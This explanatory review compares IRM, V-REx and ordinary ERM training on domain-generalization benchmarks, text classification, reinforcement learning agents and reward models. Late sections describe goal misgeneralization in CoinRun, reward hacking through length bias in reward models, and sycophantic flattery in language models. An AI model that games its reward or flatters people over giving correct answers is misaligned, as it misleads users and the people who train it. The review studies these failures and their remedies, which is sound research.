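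On Colored MNIST, selecting models with labeled test data recovered good IRM networks that the usual rule had discarded. This does not seem to happen on the picture datasets. With test data for selection, the average over the five datasets is 65.0% for ERM, 60.6% for IRM and 62.5% for V-REx, so ERM's lead is larger than under the usual rule. DomainNet is again the main reason, since IRM scores only 28.0% there. IRM's networks may have deteriorated late in training, and earlier versions could not be selected because this rule considers only the final checkpoint of each run. But ERM still has the highest average without DomainNet, at 70.9% against 68.7% for IRM and 70.6% for V-REx.

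The choice of network mattered more than any of the 14 methods. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the image datasets by 3.7 points. Many earlier papers had compared a new method on one network with older results on another. ERM with a good network beat the best published results on average. A later benchmark study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), likewise attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

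Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that nobody can rigorously prove a broad claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because every test uses particular datasets and settings. They also point out that most of the methods can match ERM trivially, because some hyperparameter settings turn them into ERM. A penalty weight near zero does this for IRM and V-REx, so a tie with ERM doesn't show that their penalties are harmless, since tuning may have switched them off.

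### Newer comparisons

The DomainBed figures date from 2020 and 2021, and many newer tables repeat them, so these tables add no evidence about the older methods. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 84.9% for V-REx on PACS, all taken from DomainBed.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) has its own figures, apparently from networks whose pretrained features stay fixed, which would explain the lower accuracies.

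| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| V-REx | 62.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |

The paper's method beats these by two to four points. That advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS. The new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This was only one test, and an easy one, but it suggests that a gain on fixed features may disappear with ordinary fine-tuning.

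IRM does far worse than ERM in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Across PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, ERM averages 59.8% and IRM 52.2%. The gap is 2.7 points on PACS and 11 points on DomainNet. On OfficeHome, IRM scores 58.2%, about six points below its DomainBed result with the same type of network, while ERM scores almost the same as it did in DomainBed. IRM evidently depends more on tuning than ERM does. That is a disadvantage, but it also makes the 7.6-point average gap a poor estimate of what IRM can do.

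*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also selects models using test data, and still describes the performance of IRM and V-REx on real datasets as poor. Both methods remain standard points of comparison. For example, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of which checkpoint to keep from a training run, includes them among its five training methods.

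Meanwhile, ordinary training has improved. *ERM++* (2023) keeps ERM's objective but makes better use of the training data, chooses model parameters more carefully and regularizes the weights. It reports a gain of more than 5% over standard ERM on five datasets. Neither IRM nor V-REx has shown a gain that large on these benchmarks.

### Why ties are expected

The first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* suggests a reason for the ties. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters the distribution of images but probably not the true relation between image and label. A sketch of a giraffe looks little like a photograph of one, but people call both giraffes. If a network trained with ERM learned that relation exactly, its predictions would be optimal in every environment. It would already satisfy IRM's constraint, so adding the penalty would not change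 the solution.

Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated this for images that people annotate. The students in their closing dialogue also discuss the case where some predictor makes no errors in any environment. Driving the training error to zero is then a sensible way to look for that predictor, although this may take data from many environments. The students expect ERM to have trouble when the environments' inputs don't overlap, or when there is too little data or model capacity.

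*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* turns the argument into a comparison of sample complexity, meaning the number of training examples that guarantees a good result. It analyzes a version of IRM that picks the predictor with the lowest risk from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$, among those whose gradient penalty is below a small tolerance. Suppose the relation between input and label is the same everywhere and the best predictor belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough for ERM to have more than

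$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ is a bound on the loss. For IRM, the corresponding number is

$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

where $L'$ bounds the gradient in the penalty and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The second term doesn't depend on the number of candidate predictors, so the first dominates when that number is large enough. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term exceeds ERM's requirement by only 4%. Both numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so they don't prove that the methods need equally much data in practice. But they give no reason to expect a winner.

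IRM has a provable advantage when part of the input is correlated with the noise in the label, either because it is an effect of the label or because the two share a hidden cause. The linear case uses the same model of the data as the original IRM theorem, with three further conditions:

- The noise in the label has the same variance in every environment.
- The environments satisfy a strong form of that theorem's general-position condition. With $d$ inputs, this takes at least $2d$ environments.
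- The set of candidates contains the right predictor and excludes any that are close to zero.

The number of examples IRM needs to bring its weights within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the correct ones then grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For polynomial relations of degree $p$, the number of environments has to grow as $d^p$. The last condition rules out the constant zero predictor by assumption, although training can produce it in practice. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof of the linear result, and the revised paper corrects it without changing the main conclusions.

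Picture benchmarks with four to six environments fall far short of these requirements. That alone doesn't explain the ties, because the same paper finds an advantage for IRM with only two training environments in experiments on colored digits. It used four versions of the task, each with color agreeing with the label at very different rates in training and at test:

- Covariate shift: the researchers colored digits at random, without flipping any labels, and then kept mostly those whose color matched the label (or, at test, mostly those whose color didn't).
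- Effect: the original Colored MNIST, in which color follows the final label.
- Hidden cause: color follows the random variable that decides whether a label gets flipped.
- Mixture: color follows the label for 80% of the images and the flip variable for the rest.

The table gives test error in percent, with ERM first and IRM second, averaged over ten trials.

| Version | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
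|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3 / 42.8 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |
| Effect | 78.0 / 77.1 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 72.0 / 32.8 |
| Hidden cause | 65.2 / 65.6 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 67.6 / 44.9 |
| Mixture | 65.4 / 67.0 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

The results fit the theory. More data brings ERM's error down to 8% under covariate shift but hardly helps it in the other versions. IRM improves in all four, though with 1,000 examples it has no real advantage over ERM in the three versions designed to favor it. In the hidden-cause version, IRM ends up only five percentage points better than guessing. All the penalty weights in the search were at least 10,000, so the selection rule could not choose a weight small enough to make IRM equivalent to ERM.

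The covariate-shift version matters most for natural images because it contains a shortcut that reverses between training and test. Color agrees with the label exactly as often as in the original task, both in training and at test. With little data, ERM relies on color and has an error of 47%. With enough data, it learns shape, because shape determines the label completely and color doesn't. A dataset can therefore contain a misleading background without IRM having any advantage over ERM.

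In the same paper's regression simulations, when a hidden common cause linked the spurious inputs to the label, IRM estimated the weights better than ERM from small samples but not from large ones. ERM's bias in that setup was too small to matter. A changing relation between input and label gives IRM an advantage only if the change biases ERM substantially.

The paper's supplement continues the dialogue between the IRM paper's two students and offers a further explanation for the ties on DomainBed. If photographs and sketches of birds end up in different regions of the representation, a constraint that compares environments has nothing to compare. For cases where the representations do overlap, one of the students suggests training a separate ERM model in each environment and checking how much the models disagree. Strong disagreement would suggest that they rely on spurious features. This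 check is attractive to run before choosing a method because it needs no data from the test environment.

### Shortcuts that change and inputs that are new

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that DomainBed's image datasets test the wrong thing. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) made this objection testable by separating two kinds of change between training and test data. Diversity shift occurs when the test data have features that never appeared in training, such as the pencil lines of a sketch. Correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both sets but has a different relation to the label in each.

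Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, and let $z$ range over values of the features that don't determine the label. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values found in only one of the two distributions and $\mathcal{T}$ those found in both. The two shifts are

$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

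$D_{div}$ and $D_{cor}$ both lie between 0 and 1. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test data. The two colors are equally common in both sets, so $D_{div}$ is 0 and $D_{cor}$ is 0.75. If all the training pictures were photographs and all the test pictures were sketches, and $z$ recorded only the style, $D_{div}$ would be 1 and $D_{cor}$ would be 0.

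Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether an image and its label came from the training or the test data. They then estimate the densities of the features the network learns. By this measure, most existing datasets show almost entirely one kind of shift. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals) show mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified version of CelebA (celebrity faces) show mainly correlation shift.

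The reply is therefore correct about three of DomainBed's five image datasets. The test accuracies (%) on the group with diversity shift were as follows:

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 70.5 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | 70.3 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 70.0 |

Only one of the 15 alternatives to ERM in the study had a higher average than ERM, by 0.6 points. Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. Ye and colleagues recommend testing every method on both groups, and think this division may explain why DomainBed found so little difference between ERM and the alternatives.

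For Colored MNIST and CelebA, the researchers selected models using data from the test environment, which gives methods like IRM the help they need. For PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, they used validation data from the training environments. Part of any difference between the two groups of datasets could therefore come from the selection rule.

Correlation shift also doesn't guarantee that IRM will outperform ERM. The covariate-shift version of the colored digits has the same color agreement rates as the original, and so the same $D_{cor}$ of 0.75 for color, but ERM does as well as IRM there once it has enough data. $D_{cor}$ measures only how the label depends on the spurious feature, but IRM's advantage depends on how the label relates to the whole input. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses the same division, describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift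 and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable related to both the features and the label. That description fits many cases, but biased selection of images can produce correlation shift without such a variable.

Someone facing an unknown environment also cannot use the measure to choose a training method, because estimating it requires labeled data from that environment. They can compare the training environments with one another, but the differences among those may not match how the new environment differs from them.

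### When training and test accuracy rise together

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a sharper version of the same criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, networks' test accuracy rises almost linearly with their accuracy in the training environments. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a benchmark can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that this strong linear trend should not appear under those conditions. Because most of the popular benchmarks show the trend, they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring the benefit of removing spurious correlations.

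The colored digits show the logic. Suppose a model follows color on a share $t$ of the images and shape on the rest. Its training accuracy is $75 + 10t$ percent, because color is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. If color agrees with the label on a share $r$ of the test images, its test accuracy is

$$75 + (100r - 75)\,t$$

| Share of test images on which color agrees | Test accuracy from shape only | Test accuracy from color only |
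|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% |

In the first row, using the shortcut raises both training and test accuracy, even though the shortcut has become less reliable, so a method that removes it will look worse than ERM. In the other rows, the models with the highest training accuracy have the lowest test accuracy. For this to happen, the shortcut only has to become less reliable than the stable feature; it doesn't have to reverse.

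A rising line is weaker evidence about any particular benchmark than this example suggests. Real networks also differ in how well they recognize objects, and better recognition raises both accuracies, which could produce a rising line even if some networks lose accuracy to a shortcut. The line shows that general ability matters more than reliance on shortcuts among the networks tested, but the shortcuts may still reduce accuracy.

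A benchmark can be a bad test of whether IRM and REx remove spurious features and still be a good sample of the changes that users encounter. If shortcuts usually weaken a little and seldom become harmful, ERM is the right choice for most users. Benchmarks assembled from convenient datasets can't show how often harmful changes occur. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that their own datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could just label some cartoons. They suggest using medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities instead.

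### Causal features in tabular data

Researchers can't simply give a model the causal features of an image, but in tables of named variables they can try to select those features themselves. This removes the question of whether a training method would have found them. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. For each task, they used knowledge of the subject to select the features that have a causal influence on the label, then compared models trained on those features with models trained on all the features.

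In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate than those with only the causal features, both in their training environments and in the new one. The drop in accuracy in the new environment was no smaller for the causal models. Training methods based on causal ideas did no better than standard models restricted to the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data either failed to run or selected features that performed no better than the researchers' own choice.

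The higher accuracy of the full models is less surprising given the earlier example of a chain from cause to label to effect. In such a chain, the effect can be considerably degraded and still predict the label at least as well as the cause does.

The result about the drop is harder to reconcile with the causal view. In the chain with $\sigma^2 = 10$, shifting the effect by 1 nearly doubles the risk of the regression on both inputs, from 0.91 to 1.74, and leaves the causal regression's risk at 10. Nastl and Hardt found no such stability in their tasks to compensate for the causal models' worse performance.

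The paper may have put some features in the wrong group, since nobody knows the full causal structure behind an outcome like unemployment. However, it reports that its findings hold up when features are reclassified.

A stronger objection is that the tables leave out some causes. The guarantee for causal predictors assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label and that the equation relating them to the label stays the same. Survey data rarely record every cause of a person's income or health, and the laws and customs that turn those causes into outcomes differ between places. The causal model can therefore lose accuracy in a new place too. Features that don't cause the label may stand in for missing causes and so make the full model more stable. If this objection is right, the theorems still hold, but their assumptions fail on the kind of data where people would like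 to use them.

The 16 tasks may also have lacked any strong intervention on a non-causal feature. Causal predictors protect against such interventions, so their benefit may not appear in a sample of existing environments. The result is good evidence for using all the features when moving a model from one region to another, but it is less relevant to someone who expects an adversary or plans to change a feature deliberately.

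### Features that ERM already learns

When ERM fails because of a shortcut, the cause may lie in the network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks normally on data with misleading cues such as backgrounds, then retrained only the final linear layer on a small set of examples in which the cue didn't predict the label. This matched or beat more complicated methods on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. The networks had evidently learned the relevant features of the object, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

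The result agrees with the REx paper's observation that a network trained on colored digits keeps getting better at classifying gray images while color still dominates its predictions. The two-bit task shows why retraining works. Suppose the frozen features are the shape bit and the color bit. Least squares on the original training data gives them weights of 0.29 and 0.60. On a balanced set, where color agrees with the label half the time, the weights become 0.5 and 0, which is the predictor that ideal IRM selects. With 300 balanced examples, the standard error of the weight on color is about 0.05. Retraining needs no penalty because color and label are uncorrelated in the new data.

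Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) similarly argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ERM already learns features good enough for new environments, and that the remaining difficulty is fitting a robust linear predictor on top of them. They find that retraining only the last layer on a small amount of labeled data from the new environment performs very well.

However, high accuracy after such retraining doesn't prove that the network has learned a stable feature. Suppose we retrain the last layer of the two-bit model on labeled data from the test environment, where color disagrees with the label 90% of the time. Least squares gives shape a weight of 0.21 and color a weight of −0.71. The retrained model always predicts the opposite of the label that color indicated in training, so it is right 90% of the time in the test environment but would be right only 15% of the time in the training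 environments. The frozen features were sufficient for the new environment, but the model still relies on the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced data give better evidence, because the spurious cue is uncorrelated with the label in them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method called DARE for users who have no labeled data from the new environment. It centers and rescales the features using each training environment's own mean and covariance, then fits one linear predictor to the adjusted features. In a new environment, users must guess the right adjustment, for example by averaging over the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over a restricted set of new environments, and report that it does as well as earlier methods or better. Its success depends on new environments differing from the old ones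 in roughly the way the adjustment assumes.

These remedies need different data, which often decides the choice between them.

| Method | Labeled data required | Other information required |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | pooled training data | none |
| IRM and REx | data from at least two training environments | which environment each example came from, and differences that expose the shortcut |
| Retraining on balanced data | ordinary training data plus a small set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label | usually what the shortcut is, in order to balance the set |
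| Retraining on the new environment | ordinary training data plus a small sample from that environment | none |
| DARE | data from several training environments | which environment each example came from, and an adjustment for the new one |

Comparing IRM with retraining on balanced data is unfair to IRM, because someone who can assemble the balanced set generally already knows the shortcut that IRM is supposed to discover. But IRM also requires extra information, at least to choose its penalty weight, and a small labeled set without the shortcut could provide it. If such a set is available, retraining the last layer on it is simpler than using it to tune a penalty.

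Retraining the last layer can't add a feature the network never learned. It also protects only against shortcuts someone thought to balance. If the balanced images of cows and camels all come from the same camera, the new last layer may ignore the ground and still rely on the camera's color tint.

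## Language models, reward models and agents

Language models are trained on text from different sources, such as encyclopedias, news sites and social media, and these sources could serve as environments. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) uses them to adapt IRM to language models, choosing the game version of IRM, in which the environments' classifiers compete.

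### Invariant language modeling

In their design, the environments share the body of the network, and each has its own output layer, or head. The model averages the heads' outputs to predict a missing word. Training cycles through the environments, and each step uses a batch of text from one environment to update only the shared body and that environment's head. The training schedule is supposed to produce the invariance, so there is no penalty weight to tune.

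In one test, Peyrard and colleagues continued training two small existing models on 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles and 60,000 full Wikipedia pages with their HTML code, treating each set as an environment. They then measured perplexity on clean articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Further training | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
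|---|---|---|
| none | 14.43 | 6.71 |
| ERM | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| separate heads, one per environment | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 4.66 | 3.79 |
| averaged heads, updated in turn | 4.43 | 3.66 |

The invariant version lowers perplexity by 6–7% relative to ERM, and the two intermediate designs show that the turn-taking contributes to this reduction. Clean articles were one of the two training environments, so the test shows that the HTML interfered less with learning, but not that the model performs better on an unfamiliar kind of text.

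A second test changed how gendered words were used in part of a Wikipedia corpus. The invariant model was less biased than the ERM model when the altered environment was less than 80% as large as the original one. Above that size the two models were indistinguishable, probably because the pooled data were already nearly balanced.

Later results on text were mixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that IRM showed no consistent advantage on the natural shifts in the WILDS benchmark, including those in text. In 2021, Yana Dranker, He He and Yonatan Belinkov tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It helped little when the environments were genres of writing, but more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

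### Planted shortcuts in text classification

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026) builds its environments in the second way. It has three classification tasks: whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. Each task has three versions, which differ in where the shortcut comes from:

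- Label: the researchers insert a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". It matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test.
- Hidden common cause: a hidden variable influences the label, and the inserted word indicates that variable's value. The word is wrong 1% and 10% of the time in training and always wrong at test.
- Selection: the researchers insert nothing, but choose texts so that an existing property matches the label 70% and 90% of the time. The property is the star rating for book reviews and the length for the other two tasks. At test it never matches.

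All the classifiers use DistilBERT, a language model from 2019 with about 66 million parameters. The researchers froze it and trained only a linear layer on top, so ERM and IRMv1 had the same features available. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
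| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM does better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, but loses 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. These are among the best results for IRM on real text, though the shifts are artificial.

The paper's search over penalty weights gives reasons for caution. The researchers compared four weights by their accuracy on the reversed data and kept 100, so the test environment influenced the choice, as it did on Colored MNIST. In the hidden-cause version, the search results also contradict the main results. ERM beats every IRM setting at every noise level, and its accuracy on news is 78% to 88%, compared with 24.4% in the table above. The researchers nevertheless write that IRM always did better, and don't explain the discrepancy.

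In the same search, whether IRM beat ERM depended on label noise. For the news task with inserted words and no noise, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% at the chosen weight. With 25% of the labels changed at random, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM rose to 80.5%. The noise makes the inserted word a better predictor of the training labels than the article itself, much as it does for color in Colored MNIST.

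### Shortcuts that IRM did not remove

Two further experiments use more meaningful shortcuts. In the first, the model has to identify which of two professions, such as physician or nurse, a short biography describes. Names and pronouns reveal the person's gender. The researchers sampled the biographies so that this gender matched the profession's majority gender 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but never at test. They also changed 25% of the training labels.

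Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the pair with the most similar biographies, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing. ERM relied less on gender in a single run with six professions, where it reached 70.6% accuracy after the reversal and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender.

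Building these environments requires knowing each person's gender, and the same information could be used to balance the training data instead. If the two environments are equally large, about a tenth of the biographies, or at least 200, go against the shortcut. The paper doesn't compare IRM with balancing or group DRO.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced an actor's name in 5% of the training film reviews, using Morgan Freeman's name if the review was positive and Adam Sandler's if it was negative. This pairing held every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then inserted the wrong name into each test review and measured how much accuracy fell.

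The published experiments on colored digits do not include this kind of direct test. Overall accuracy in the table covers reviews with the right name, the wrong name and no inserted name.

| Training | Fall on negative reviews (points) | Fall on positive reviews (points) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.1 | 15.1 | 73.9 |
| IRM, weight 10 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 74.5 |
| IRM, weight 50 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 73.2 |
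| IRM, weight 75 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 72.6 |
| IRM, weight 100 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 70.4 |

No penalty weight removed the shortcut for negative reviews. At a weight of 100, accuracy falls by only 4.9 points on average, partly because inserting Sandler's name now makes the classifier more accurate on positive reviews, which offsets some of the fall elsewhere. The paper suggests that DistilBERT may have learned associations of unequal strength for the two names in its original training, so a single penalty weight can't work for both.

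### Agents with a misleading sensor

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested the penalties on reinforcement learning agents. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where agents control simulated bodies such as a walker or a finger that spins an object. The agent received noisy readings of the body's state, plus noise-free copies of one or two of those readings multiplied by a factor. This factor was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test.

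Both training environments shared one representation. It was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and by predicting the next three rewards given the next three actions. The copy helps with these predictions because it has no noise, but the meaning of its values depends on the scale.

The researchers tuned the penalties on a separate task, swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They tried four penalty weights and three points in training at which to increase the penalty, and chose a weight of 1 and an increase after 10,000 iterations. They then ran one evaluation, with ten random seeds, on each of two other tasks. This is sounder than tuning on a task's own test data. At scale 3, REx earned higher returns (total reward) than both IRM and ERM on both tasks. The paper plots the returns but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the advantage is hard to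 state.

It is also unclear why REx did better. Suppose a linear model estimates a reading with variance 1 from the scaled copy and a noisy version with noise variance 0.01. ERM on both training environments puts a weight of 0.91 on the noisy version and 0.05 on the copy. The model's squared error rises from 0.009 in training to 0.014 at test, slightly worse than the 0.010 from using the noisy version alone. A neural network could do worse by comparing the two inputs to infer whether the scale is 1 or 2, because that rule may fail at 3. But the rule would have about the same risk in both training environments, so REx wouldn't penalize it. An experiment that changed only the copy would show whether the REx agents had stopped using it.

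### Goals that coincide in training

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry about a similar failure, in which an agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. The agent can then competently pursue the wrong thing in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralization.

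Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but in all of them it could get the coin by going to the end.

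IRM and REx couldn't have distinguished the two rules either. Both rules earn the same reward in every training level, so both would look stable however those levels were divided into environments. Langosco and colleagues then found that varying the coin's position in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, without any invariance penalty.

Ordinary training can benefit from so few levels because reaching the coin always brings the reward, while reaching the end of the level doesn't. But in Colored MNIST, the intended feature predicts the label less well than the shortcut does, so a few unusual images wouldn't change what ERM learns. So whether a special objective helps depends on whether the intended goal predicts the training reward better than its substitute when the two differ.

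### Invariance in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training.

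High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out such a problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards that had very low test error but led to poor behavior when an agent optimized them. Optimization is a kind of intervention, since it pushes a feature like length far beyond its usual range.

Recent remedies borrow the idea of invariance but use different constraints from IRM and REx. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires that a score stay the same when an irrelevant property of the answer changes. In practice, it penalizes differences between the distributions of the model's outputs for, say, short and long answers. This penalty resembles the matching term that Guo and colleagues added to IRM, and it requires someone to name the unwanted property. If long answers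 are better on average because they contain more correct information, forcing the scores to have the same distribution at every length also discards part of that difference in quality.

Other methods change the training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds comparisons between an answer to the question and an answer to some other question. Both answers may be long or heavily formatted, so the reward model can't reliably use these features to choose between them. The accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A language model trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of comparisons in a test that adjusts for length, up from 33.5%.

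*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model which qualities should determine an answer's score. It then generates pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and other pairs, labeled as ties, that differ mostly in irrelevant ways. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points. These pairs are close to interventions on individual answers, so they provide more direct evidence about each feature than a comparison between environments. But their quality is limited by how well the language model judges which qualities matter.

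Finding the causes of a label cannot solve the problem of flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. When they do, flattery is a real cause of the recorded preference. If raters in every environment share this weakness, flattery is also a stable cause, and an ideal version of IRM would keep it. Removing it requires better labels or an explicit decision that flattery shouldn't count.

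### Scale and varied data

Robert Kirk and David Krueger, who led the REx paper, argued in 2022 that larger models and datasets may not remove errors of this kind. In their essay *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, they say that a large network trained with ERM on a fixed, diverse dataset may still rely on correlations that fail in new situations. They consider this especially dangerous when people use a system trained for prediction to make decisions, because its actions can break the correlations it learned. For example, in the chain from cause to label to effect, intervening on the effect breaks its correlation with the label.

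Lopez-Paz (2026) makes a related argument about language models in *Against All Likelihood*. A model gives a false statement a high probability if the training text repeats it often enough, and more text of the same kind reinforces it. He proposes judging a statement by whether it holds across independent sources. If the largest source gives Berlin as the capital of France and every other source gives Paris, we should believe the others.

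The example supports training on varied data more clearly than it supports adding an invariance constraint. Suppose the largest source supplies 90% of the text and gives Berlin as the answer, while nine small sources supply the rest and give Paris. Ordinary training on the pooled text favors Berlin, but giving every source equal weight makes Paris nine times as likely as Berlin. Neither method would remove a mistake that all ten sources copied from the same textbook.

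The opposing view is that large datasets already contain the cases that separate causes from shortcuts, including descriptions of experiments. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert who performed experiments. At test, the agents could experiment for themselves and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data. They also report that language models could apply such strategies after a few examples with explanations. The theorem on robust agents also supports this view, since it implies that training across enough different environments rewards causal knowledge.

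Neither result shows that a model will use causal knowledge whenever a shortcut is available, and Kirk and Krueger's argument doesn't show that shortcuts will persist in data as varied as a modern training set. "Scale" can mean more data of the same kind or more varied data. In CoinRun, a hundred thousand levels of the same kind did not correct the agent's goal, but a small share of levels of a different kind largely did. To correct a goal this way, someone has to think of the relevant variation, or the data have to contain it by chance. It is also hard to produce training examples in which an answer is bad but even careful raters can't tell.

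### Use by frontier developers

No frontier developer is known to have reported using IRM or REx to train a released model. Researchers at Google DeepMind co-wrote *RRM* and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, but the methods in both papers rely on added data, and publishing a method doesn't show that a company uses it in its products.

Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the IRM paper who works at Meta, describes maximum likelihood, a form of ERM, as the dominant training principle for large language models. He calls the evidence that IRM improves on ERM "limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of optimizing the IRM objective and to single labels, which provide too little information per example to identify a stable mechanism. He still defends the principle of invariance, but suggests testing it while a language model is in use, because its long, structured answers offer more to compare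 than a single label.
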